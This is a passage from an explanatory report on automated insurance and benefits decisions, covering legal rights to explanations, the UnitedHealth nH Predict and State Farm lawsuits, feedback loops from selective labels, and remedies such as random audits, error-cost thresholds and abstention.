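Ruth has less protection than Dahl. The Act excludes a company's records of its own dealings with a customer, so it generally doesn't cover the trip log from her insurer's own app. It covers reports that insurers use to decide whom to insure and at what price, but in *Hovater v. Equifax* (1987) a federal appeals court held that it didn't cover a report an insurer used to assess a claim. A driver can therefore dispute data that passes from a carmaker to a broker to an insurer, but loses that right if one insurer collects the data itself and uses it to judge claims, which is the situation where the conflict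 of interest is greatest.

European law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice held that the GDPR entitles her to learn which of her personal data the assessment used and how it led to the result, in terms she can understand. The credit agency can't meet this requirement by giving her a complicated formula, but it may be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

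An explanation of that kind would help Ruth. Her insurer might tell her that the software would not have classified her as distracted if her phone had stayed still in the last second before the crash. She would then know which reading to challenge, and could say that the phone slid when she braked. To have a right to this explanation, she would have to live in the EU and show that the handler had added little to the software's finding, because the right applies to automated decisions.

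California's privacy agency has written rules with a similar aim. Businesses must tell people before using an automated system for significant decisions about them, offer a way to opt out (with exceptions), and explain on request how the system works and what it concluded about them. Those that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules protect independent contractors as well as employees, including the app-based drivers whom SB 947 left out. But they apply only where a business uses the output without human involvement. A person counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft listed insurance among the significant decisions, but the final version does not.

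| | Fair Credit Reporting Act | GDPR after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | California's privacy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Outside agencies' reports used for insurance pricing, jobs or credit | Automated decisions with serious effects | Automated decisions on jobs, pay, health care, housing, education and lending |
| What the person can get | The report itself | An explanation of how their data led to the result | An explanation of the system's logic and its output |
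| How an error gets corrected | The agency has to reinvestigate | The person can contest the decision and demand a human review | The person can ask for corrections, and in some cases appeal to a human |
| Can the person sue? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Would it help Ruth? | Not against her insurer's own app | Perhaps, if she lived in the EU | No, because it leaves out insurance |

### Finding the error

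A person who gets the record may still be unable to see what is wrong with it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines how companies and public bodies resist requests for evidence about their software. They often argue, as Meta does, that humans made the decision and the software played a minor part. They also argue that a general description of the method is enough, or that the details are a trade secret. Together these arguments produce what the paper calls a "Catch-22", in which a court won't order disclosure until the challenger shows why the evidence matters, and the challenger can't show that without the evidence.

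Some of the best evidence comes from criminal trials involving TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which one side sought its source code, and judges refused to order disclosure in 21 of them. A California court reasoned that published accounts of the method were enough. A New Jersey court disagreed and ordered access, noting that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven studies supporting it. The court also knew that a judge in an earlier case had ordered the release of the code for a similar program, FST, and that an audit had then found that FST left out certain data. The omission could overstate the likelihood of guilt, and the program's documentation did not reveal it.

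Ruth's insurer might similarly tell her that its software "detects phone handling from motion sensors". That could be accurate without telling her whether the software checks if the phone moved before or after the brakes went on.

Ruth may not need the source code to find out. Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another. An expert could feed the software copies of her trip record in which the phone moves slightly earlier or later, and see when the label changes. Ruth would learn what she needs without the insurer disclosing its code. But someone has to pay the expert, and the insurer has to have kept the version of the software that it used to judge her. Testing an updated model may reveal little about her claim.

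#### Fraudsters and trade secrets

Insurers reasonably object that disclosing this information could help people commit fraud. A fraudster who learns that the software looks for a moving phone will put his phone in a holder before he stages a crash. Someone who files many small claims and collects the explanations could work out the rules bit by bit.

In the fraud example, the detector caught 180 of 200 false claims and wrongly flagged 490 honest ones, each worth $1,000. Suppose disclosure helps cheats so much that the detector catches only 100 false claims. The insurer then pays an extra $80,000 in false claims. If the insurer refuses every flagged claim, honest customers recover more than that once disclosure lets 81 of the 490, or about one in six, clear themselves. Whether that many could do so is unknown, and a professional gang might learn to evade the detector altogether. The insurer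 would also count both sums as losses, so it is poorly placed to judge whether disclosure does more good than harm.

The risk that disclosure will help cheats depends on what the insurer discloses and when. Publishing the exact threshold in advance helps them most. Ruth needs the readings from her own trip more than she needs the threshold, and showing her those readings after the crash helps cheats much less because the trip is already over.

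Trade secrets are easier to deal with, since a court can let an expert examine software under an order not to reveal it. The EU court took a similar approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, requiring a company that claims secrecy to show the material to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. The EU court also ruled out national laws that always put trade secrets first. California's rules favour companies more, letting them leave out trade secrets and anything that would weaken their defences against fraud. The business itself first decides what to leave out, and the person asking can't sue over that decision.

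### How many people appeal

The best American figures on appeals are for health insurance. The marketplace and Medicare Advantage figures below come from KFF, and the Medicaid figures come from the inspector general of the US health department. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare benefits. Private companies also run many of the plans in Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes.

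| Type of insurance | Year | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded, at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov marketplace plans (claims) | 2023 | Under 1% | 44% |
| Medicare Advantage (requests for approval) | 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicaid managed care (requests for approval) | 2019 | 11% | 36% |
| Employer plans | – | No comparable national figures | No comparable national figures |

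The rows aren't strictly comparable, because a doctor who wants approval for a treatment has a reason to appeal, whereas a denied claim may be a small bill for treatment the patient has already had. Some people also don't appeal because they don't know they can. In a 2023 KFF survey, about six in ten insured adults did not know that they could appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. People with private cover generally have that right, and an outside reviewer is most likely to look at a case afresh. KFF notes that patients and doctors now use AI to write appeals, which may lead more people to challenge denials.

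In Medicare Advantage, patients or doctors appealed 115 of every 1,000 denials, and the insurers reversed 93 of those and upheld 22. This doesn't show that about 80% of all denials are wrong, because people are more likely to appeal the denials they expect to win. Nobody tested the other 885, so the appeal figures alone are consistent with anywhere from about 9% of denials being wrong, if all 885 were correct, to about 98%, if none were.

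The next table assumes that appeals are always decided correctly and shows the conditions under which different error rates would produce the same 93 reversals and 22 failed appeals.

| Wrong denials per 1,000 | Share of wrong denials appealed | Share of correct denials appealed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 2.4% |
| 200 | 47% | 2.8% |
| 500 | 19% | 4.4% |
| 807 | 12% | 11% |

The 80% figure is right only if people appeal correct and wrong denials equally often, which is hard to believe. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake, because the doctor may have sent in a missing document with the appeal.

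Checking a random sample of all denials shows the error rate. The inspector general did this for requests that large Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in one week of June 2019 and found that 13% met Medicare's rules. That is far below 80%, but it still affects many patients. The error rate among unappealed decisions can be much higher. Michigan reversed about 70% of the unappealed fraud findings it reviewed.

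### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, includes a reversal rate of this kind. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in a fall in 2022. According to the complaint, his UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage plan stopped paying for his nursing home after 19 days of physical therapy, although he was still very weak. His family paid about $150,000 for his care over the following year, until he died. His estate and others sued in November 2023 over a program called nH Predict. The case concerns medical records rather than monitored behaviour, but it shows how far a challenge to a company's software can get.

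nH Predict estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. STAT, a medical news site, reported in 2023 that it compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of patients in a database of six million, and predicts how long the patient will stay in a nursing home and when they will leave. It belongs to naviHealth, which began managing such care for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019 and which UnitedHealth bought in 2020.

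The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these predictions in place of doctors' judgement, and that the tool has a 90% error rate, meaning that patients who appeal win more than 90% of the time. That figure is a good reason to investigate the tool, but it isn't an error rate, because it covers only the denials that patients appealed. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures were right, about two of every 1,000 denials would be reversed, and the other 998 could be almost all right or almost all wrong.

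UnitedHealth Group denies that the nH Predict tool decides anything. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls nH Predict a "care support tool" that helps patients and staff plan ahead. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work with patients and nursing homes and can approve care. If a coordinator can't tell whether a patient still qualifies, one of about 122 doctors reviews the case individually, and only these doctors can refuse to pay.

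That would be a real safeguard if the coordinators were free to decide which cases to send to the doctors. STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted. If so, the prediction could determine when a doctor reviews a patient's case, even though the doctor signs the denial.

#### The surviving claims and the search for evidence

Judge John Tunheim dismissed part of the case in February 2025. Several claims, including those under state laws against unfair insurance practices, failed because federal Medicare law overrides most state regulation of Medicare plans, as AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit* explains. Two claims, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract, survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff"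 and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The plaintiffs can therefore win by proving that software made the decisions, whether or not they were medically right. If an insurer had promised less in its documents, all the claims against it might have been dismissed.

UnitedHealth then asked to split discovery into two stages. In the first, the plaintiffs would see only evidence on whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in their own cases, and UnitedHealth could seek to end the case before they saw anything else. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in September 2025 because the facts about the named patients were intertwined with those about the other patients.

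She went further in March 2026, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

| UnitedHealth had to hand over | UnitedHealth could withhold |
|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals, and whether its makers meant it to replace doctors' decisions | Its source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
| Policies and staff training for nursing home claims since January 2017 | Policies for types of facility where it doesn't use the tool |
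| Savings it expected on this kind of care, and related records of the naviHealth purchase | Its overall revenue and profits |
| Records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
| Government investigations of the tool, and its own AI Review Board's documents on it | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |

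UnitedHealth had objected to producing anything from before July 2019, when it started using the tool. Elkins answered that the purpose was to compare the years before and after. She cited a US Senate staff report that found the company's denial rate for this kind of care had more than doubled after the change. Something else, such as stricter policies adopted at the same time, could have caused the rise, and the older documents may show the cause.

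Being refused the source code probably does the plaintiffs little harm, because their contract claims depend on who made the decisions. Staff instructions and performance targets are better evidence of that than code. The guidelines and rules would matter much more if a patient had to prove that the tool was wrong about her recovery.

No court has decided whether nH Predict denied anyone care. UnitedHealth got an extra month, until 29 April, to produce records going back nearly nine years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial documents*. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected patients, and set about December 2027 as the date by which the case should be ready for trial. In September,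 Elkins postponed an earlier deadline for expert evidence by a month and invited proposals for changing the others, so the trial may come later still. UnitedHealth again denied all liability that month in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026).

The Meta employees are in a weaker position than the UnitedHealth plaintiffs, who had written promises to rely on and a public court that could order disclosure for thousands of patients at once. Meta's employees have to request disclosure from separate arbitrators in private proceedings.

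### Being made whole

A quick appeal matters more to a nursing home patient than later compensation. Medicare patients generally get two days' notice that their cover is ending, and have until noon on the day before it ends to ask for a fast review by an independent organisation. This can leave someone recovering from a fall about a day to understand the notice and respond. Patients who lose the review must pay or leave, and STAT found that some who won received another notice soon afterwards. By February 2026, three of the eight named plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case were the estates of people who had died.

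It is also uncertain what money they could recover. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) describes two ways to measure the loss. One is the harm from the broken promises, which could include what families paid for care. The other is how much all members overpaid for a plan that, according to the plaintiffs, came with less review by doctors than it promised. The second is simpler to calculate for a large group because nobody has to examine each patient's recovery.

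UnitedHealth wants to defeat the second measure of damages with the filed rate doctrine, which stopped Allstate's customers from recovering higher premiums under many of their claims. The plaintiffs objected that the company had known about this theory of damages for years and raised the defence far too late. Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to raise it on 1 September, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), but did not decide whether the defence is valid. The plaintiffs cite an earlier Minnesota ruling that the defence fails where an insurer never told the regulator about the disputed practice.

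Ruth's loss is easy to measure, but even if she wins the whole $10,000, a lawyer who takes a third of it would leave her with about $6,700. A complaint to a regulator or an ombudsman is free, though it takes time, so for a claim of this size it is the better route wherever the body can order payment.

She also needs the insurer to correct its records. If it pays her but leaves "distracted" in her file, her next premium could rise, and a shared claims database may list the crash as partly her fault, where other insurers can see it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act does help her with the database, because such databases count as reporting agencies. She can dispute the entry and, once the agency corrects it, have the agency notify companies that recently received the old version. The Act doesn't require her insurer to do the same for its own records.

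## Changing what the system is trained and paid to do

If the label "distracted" stays in Ruth's file, it can harm other drivers too, because her insurer may use the file to train the next version of its software. If she gives up and accepts the $10,000, her file will look the same as the file of a driver who really was holding her phone.

### How a model learns from its own mistakes

Training data has *selective labels* when it contains the truth only about the cases someone chose to investigate. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether the defendant would have returned for trial. Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper. If doctors give the definitive test only to patients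 who already seem ill, they can misjudge how accurate their first impressions are.

Revelas, Boldea and Werker explain in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) that insurers typically investigate the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud and never those with the lowest. Nobody then finds out whether the software rated the low-probability claims correctly.

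An insurer's labels can also be wrong. In the fraud example, the insurer refuses all 670 flagged claims, and 49 of the 490 honest claimants get the refusal overturned. If the insurer records every other refusal as correct, its data will show 621 of the 670 claims, or 93%, as false, when the real share is 27%.

Retraining on such data can turn a slight error into a large one. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 crash claims a year in which the driver's phone moved and 10,000 in which it didn't, and 5% of the drivers in each group were at fault. The first version of the software wrongly treats movement as slightly suspicious. The insurer has the staff to dispute 1,000 claims a year, so it disputes 600 from the first group and 400 from the second. One in ten blameless drivers whose claims are disputed gets the decision reversed. The insurer records all other drivers with disputed claims as at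 fault, and all drivers with undisputed claims as blameless.

| | Phone moved | Phone stayed still |
|---|---|---|
| Claims each year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Drivers really at fault | 500 | 500 |
| Disputed in year 1 | 600 | 400 |
| Recorded as at fault in year 1 | 543 | 362 |
| Disputed in year 2 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Recorded as at fault in year 2 | 905 | 0 |

After the first year, drivers whose phones moved appear to be at fault 50% more often than the others. If the insurer therefore disputes only the claims of drivers whose phones moved in the second year, the new data will contain no at-fault drivers whose phones stayed still. A proper investigation of the first year's disputed claims would have found 5% of drivers at fault in both groups (30 of 600 and 20 of 400).

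In *5 Issues for Policyholders Pursuing Recovery Litigation To Consider*, Skidmore (2024) warned that claims software could drift further towards its original bias in this way. He is a lawyer for policyholders and offered no data, and no insurer appears to have published figures showing how often this happens.

Insurers have a sound reason to train on suspicions, because confirmed cases are rare. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026) compared two models for finding money laundering among insurance claims. The model trained only on confirmed laundering put 53% of the laundering cases among the few percent of claims it ranked highest. The model that counted every investigated claim as a positive example put almost two thirds of them there. But its positive examples included customers whom investigators had cleared, so it partly predicts whom investigators will suspect.

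### Feedback loops, from policing to insurance

The best-known research on this problem concerns software used to decide where police patrol. In 2016 Lum and Isaac simulated using one such program, PredPol, to find drug crime in Oakland, California. The program kept sending officers to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved away from the true pattern of drug use.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues showed why with a simple model. An urn contains red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching area and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. When both areas have the same crime rate, the eventual mix of colours depends on chance and the starting mix, so the police never learn that the rates are equal. When the rates are 10%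 and 11%, the area with the 11% rate eventually gets all the patrols, although it has only about 52% of the crime.

Residents' crime reports don't depend on where the police go, so they weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it. Ensign and colleagues removed it by giving less weight to crimes that officers discover in areas they visit often.

In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. Predictive software was fairer and more accurate on average than the older practice of sending officers to known hot spots, which also created a feedback loop. But the software's bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some versions of the simulation, the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, unlike in the Oakland study. The direction of a loop evidently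 depends on the local data, so an operator can't assume it knows which group will be harmed.

Semsar and colleagues also describe a simulation of Bogotá in which the software predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims reported fewer crimes, whatever the real crime rate. An insurer that relied on complaints to correct its data would have a similar problem, since customers who seldom complain would look guiltier. Its feedback loop could also be worse than the one in policing, because officers add crimes they have found, whereas an uncontested denial may involve no wrongdoing.

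Revelas and colleagues simulated the insurance version in 50 runs of 1,000 investigations each. When the insurer always investigated the most suspicious claim, it kept choosing the same kind of claim and settled on wrong estimates of what predicts fraud. When it chose claims at random, with probability proportional to their predicted probability of fraud, its estimates settled around the right values. A claim with a predicted fraud probability of 80% was then four times as likely to be investigated as one with 20%. The simulated claims had only two characteristics, and every investigation revealed the truth, which real investigations may not.

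### Huskey v. State Farm

A lawsuit against State Farm concerns the first step of such a loop, in which an insurer chooses whose claims to examine closely. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner, sued in December 2022, saying the company had repeatedly delayed assessing hail damage to her house, demanded extra information and refused part of her claim. In *Huskey v. State Farm Fire and Casualty Company*, she alleges that software separates potentially fraudulent or complex "high touch" claims from simple ones, using data that stands in for race.

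Her lawyers relied on a New York University law centre's survey of more than 800 State Farm customers in six Midwestern states. According to NPR Illinois (2022), they alleged that the company was 39% more likely to ask Black homeowners for more information. State Farm said that the suit "does not reflect the values we hold". A difference that large deserves an explanation, but a customer survey can't show whether software caused it.

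In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed some of the claims but let one under the Fair Housing Act continue. She found that the plaintiffs "plausibly allege a connection" between State Farm's policy and the racial disparities, as Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023) reports. The case then slowed over whether the alleged tools existed. In February 2024 a magistrate judge wrote that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". He told both sides to identify the tools before exploring how State Farm used them.

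In January 2025 another magistrate judge granted State Farm a protective order and denied most of the plaintiffs' request for more evidence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Notification of Docket Entry* (2025). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* reports that in February 2026 the parties were still exchanging evidence and the court had not ruled on the plaintiffs' request to represent other customers. No court has found that State Farm discriminated.

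There is no public evidence that State Farm retrains software on the results of its own scrutiny. If an insurer did, extra questions could easily start a feedback loop, because people who have to answer more questions have more chances to contradict themselves.

### Remedies tried and untried

Several remedies could change what the software learns or what its operator gains. Governments and companies have tried parts of each, mostly outside car insurance.

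| Remedy | Tried in practice | Simulated or only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Reviews of denied food aid and Medicare Advantage requests; random investigation of some insurance claims | Audits that decide when fraud software may act alone |
| Error costs | Standards of proof in court | A public cost ratio for claims software |
| Credit for favourable evidence | A duty on English police to look for it | Scoring software on it |
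| Abstention | Sending doubtful claims to staff | Automatic payment if nobody resolves the doubt in time |
| Payment reform | Fees that auditors lose on appeal; bonuses for accurate food aid | Penalties for insurers based on random audits of denials |

### Random audits

In a random audit, someone re-examines a random sample of decisions, whether or not anyone complained. Suppose auditors check 400 of an insurer's denials and find that 40 were wrong. The estimated error rate is 10%, and the usual margin of error is

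1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.03

so the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%. The margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of denials, so a large insurer needs no bigger a sample than a medium-sized one. At $100 per check, the audit costs $40,000.

The sample should include claims that the software did not flag, since it would otherwise learn nothing about them. Finding the false ones requires a large sample. In the fraud example, only 20 of the 9,330 unflagged claims were false, so a sample of 400 would contain about one, with a roughly 40% chance of containing none. Comparing groups also requires large samples. With 200 denials from each of two groups and error rates of around 10%, auditors could not reliably detect a gap of less than about six percentage points.

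Statisticians have looked for ways to do without random audits. A model trained on claims that experts chose to investigate overestimates the risk of fraud. In *Selection bias and auditing policies for insurance claims*, Pinquet, Guillén and Ayuso (2007) tested a correction for this bias on data from an insurer that had investigated some claims at random. The correction came close to the results from random audits, but it was somewhat unstable when they changed which characteristics went into the model.

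De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections for missing outcomes often fail. If an insurer never investigates a certain kind of claim, it has no results to give extra weight to. They suggest using experts' decisions in place of the missing outcomes where the experts consistently agree. That could work in a hospital, but an insurer's claims handlers might consistently agree on a mistake that profits the insurer. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers only by assuming that every kind of case has some chance of revealing its outcome, and that the recorded data explain which cases do. Both assumptions hold if the insurer chooses which claims to investigate at random.

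The United States already audits denials in its food aid programme, SNAP. Reviewers in each state examine a sample of cases in which the state refused, ended or suspended a household's benefits. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports that 17% of these decisions were inaccurate in the 2023 fiscal year, and that 44.5% had an error of some kind. The second figure can include households that really were ineligible, because an unclear notice also counts as an error, according to the New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report*.

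In the audits reported in USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025), the 2024 rate for all errors also varied widely by state, from 7% in South Dakota to 82% in Georgia, and was 44% nationally. The national rate was 23% in 2016, so seven years of measurement did not reduce it.

An insurer could game an audit by controlling what goes into it. If the insurer closes a claim because the customer "did not respond", it may not count that as a denial, and auditors who sample only denials will miss the claim. An outsider should therefore draw the sample from a list of all claims filed. Like any second check, the audit also needs evidence from outside the original file.

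### Putting a price on each error

Someone has to decide how sure the software must be before an insurer refuses to pay. Let C_d be the cost of a wrongful denial, C_p the cost of a wrongful payment, and p the probability that the claimant is at fault. Denying the claim costs (1 − p) × C_d on average, and paying it costs p × C_p. Denial is the cheaper choice only when

p > C_d ÷ (C_d + C_p)

The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and 90% if a wrongful denial is nine times as bad as the other error. In the fraud example only 27% of flags are right, so at a threshold of 90% the insurer should not refuse any claim on a flag alone. Even when a fully independent second check confirms the flags, only 87% are right, which is still below the threshold.

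Engineers can use the same costs, instead of average payout, to choose between versions of the software. For example, they could compare the original detector with a stricter one that catches only 60% of false claims but wrongly flags only 1% of honest ones. Suppose the insurer refuses every claim its detector flags, and nobody appeals.

| | Original detector | Stricter detector |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claims refused | 490 | 98 |
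| False claims paid | 20 | 80 |
| Total payout at $1,000 a claim | $9.33 million | $9.78 million |
| Error cost, with a wrongful denial counting as nine wrongful payments | 4,430 | 962 |

A manager who looks at payouts will choose the original detector, while one who looks at error costs will choose the stricter one. Paying every claim would have an even lower error cost, 200, because neither detector's flags are right often enough to justify refusing a claim. But this calculation ignores deterrence. An insurer known to pay every claim would soon receive more false ones, so insurers still have good reason to use the flags to decide whom to investigate.

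Only someone who counts the customer's loss as well as the insurer's will set the costs sensibly. Refusing a valid claim often saves the insurer money, and in that case its own C_d is negative. The denial formula then gives a threshold below zero, and the insurer gains by refusing everyone.

Courts have long made similar choices. A civil court that decides on the balance of probabilities in effect treats a wrong finding for either side as equally bad. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which implies convicting only when the probability of guilt is above about 91%. A regulator could set a ratio for claims software, perhaps a higher one for a nursing home stay than for a cracked windscreen. No insurer appears to publish the ratio it uses now.

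Public agencies often reveal their priorities indirectly. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) classifies six welfare systems partly by whether their budget requests and public reports emphasise money saved and violations detected, or people reached and harm prevented. It also records whether the state or the recipient bears the consequences of a false positive. An agency that advertises only its savings probably gives little weight to wrongful denials.

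A threshold is easy to evade if the probabilities are wrong. Software trained on uncontested denials would put the chance that a flagged claim is false at 93%, which meets a 90% threshold even though most of the flagged claims are honest. The threshold therefore needs random audits to check the probabilities. An insurer could also follow the threshold for outright denials but delay doubtful claims or keep asking for documents until the customer gives up.

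### Credit for evidence in the customer's favour

Software scored only on finding fraud has no incentive to look for a dashcam recording that would clear Ruth. Its developers could also score it on finding evidence that helps customers. If auditors found 50 important facts that helped customers in a set of claims, and the software had reported 20 of them, it would score 40%. Developers could also hide a favourable item, such as a witness's email, in a test file and check whether the software reports it.

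English law similarly requires police investigators to pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, whether these point towards or away from the suspect. The rule does not always work, and courts have overturned convictions because the police or prosecutors withheld evidence that would have helped the defence. Scoring the software could work better than a duty because it would show how often the software misses something, but nobody seems to have tested this on insurance claims.

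The obvious way to game the score is to report many trivial facts, such as that Ruth has a valid licence and paid her premium on time, so auditors would have to count only facts that could change the result. An insurer could also avoid collecting favourable evidence. If nobody asked a passenger for a statement, the file would contain none for the software to miss, so the auditors would have to look outside the file.

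### Letting the system say "not enough evidence"

A claims system should be able to abstain by returning "not enough evidence" instead of a verdict. Its scoring has to reward abstention too, because Xu's experiment found that language models often take a side on mixed evidence even when they are allowed to answer "conflicting". If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing, the software does best by always guessing. If a wrong finding of fault loses nine points, finding fault scores better on average than abstaining only when the software is more than 90% sure.

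*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) applies abstention to a whole range of cases. The software scores each transaction, but it may approve or block transactions in a given score range only if recent random audits show that its errors there are below a limit. All other transactions go to a person. The organisation sets separate limits for wrong approvals and wrong blocks. If the evidence for approving and for blocking overlaps, the software may still approve transactions but may no longer block them.

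Deng tried this on three sets of financial transactions with simulated audits. The software could handle between 67% and 84% of the transactions, while staff had to review between 24% and 46%. These shares overlap because staff also audited some transactions that the software had handled. Too few audits made the software wait longer for permission to act, while too many took up the time that automation was supposed to save.

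Deng also proves that past audits can't guarantee the current error rate unless someone assumes a limit on how fast it can change. An insurer that assumed its error rate was nearly constant could keep using old audits long after its customers or software had changed. A regulator should therefore check that assumption as carefully as it checks the audits.

Abstention helps Ruth only if the insurer doesn't keep her money while her claim waits for review. An insurer could let its software abstain on every expensive claim, so those claims need the same payment deadline as other claims awaiting review. The deadline would attract some fraud, because cheats would try to make their claims hard to resolve. The insurer might therefore need more time when it can give a specific reason to suspect fraud.

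### Paying for accuracy

A flat fee per claim would remove the reward that WISeR's contractors get for each refusal, but it would reward speed. A reviewer who earns $50 per file whatever the result will make more money by spending five minutes on each than an hour. If agreeing with the software is the quickest option, the reviewer will tend to agree.

Penalties for reversed decisions make carelessness expensive, but only when customers appeal. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 claims of $1,000 each. If 100 customers win on appeal and the penalty is $5,000 each time, the insurer pays $500,000. If it makes appeals so tedious that only 50 customers win, it pays $250,000, even though its decisions are no better. The penalty can also make the insurer's staff reluctant to correct mistakes, because each correction would cost the company money.

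A regulator could avoid this by basing the penalty on random audits. If auditors check 400 of the 10,000 refusals and find 40 wrong, the best estimate is that 1,000 were wrong in total. To allow for chance, the regulator could use the low end of the margin of error, 7%, and charge for 700. At $1,500 each, the insurer would owe $1.05 million, slightly more than the $1 million it kept by refusing the valid claims. Discouraging appeals would not reduce the penalty. Medicare's auditors already extrapolate from samples when they reclaim money from doctors and hospitals that overbilled, but applying the method to insurers' denials would be new.

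The penalty also has to cover errors in both directions, which a new penalty in US food aid fails to do. From the 2028 fiscal year, most states whose payment error rate is 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits. The rate counts both overpayments and underpayments. USDA (2026) put the national rate for 2025 at 10.62%, and Grocery Dive reports that all but ten states were above 6%. But as CBPP (2026), a research group that opposed the cuts to SNAP, points out, "denials to eligible families don't count". A state that wrongly refuses a family makes no payment, so the refusal doesn't raise its error rate.

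CBPP says some states have tried to reduce errors partly by making it harder for eligible families to get aid. The anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) reports that Arizona's caseload fell by half between January 2025 and February 2026, and blames wrongful denials and obstacles to applying. Those probably explain part of the drop, but the law that introduced the cost-sharing also tightened work requirements, so some of the families who lost aid were no longer eligible.

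Corinth (2026), in *State Incentives and Caseload Responses to SNAP Cost Sharing*, shows that a state can lower its SNAP error rate by enrolling an eligible household if it expects fewer errors with that household than with the average one. In a state with a 10% error rate, adding a family with an expected error of 5% brings the rate down. The state gains from turning away a family only if that family's expected error is above average, and such families may well be those whose wages change from month to month. Claims software with a similar objective could learn to refuse complicated claims and pay easy ones.

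Until 2018 the federal government also paid states bonuses for good performance in SNAP, including accuracy. In 2017 Virginia and Wisconsin each agreed to pay about $7 million to settle allegations that they had biased their own reviews to report fewer errors and collect the bonuses. An insurer that earned a bonus for accuracy would face the same temptation, so it should not conduct the audit or choose the auditor.
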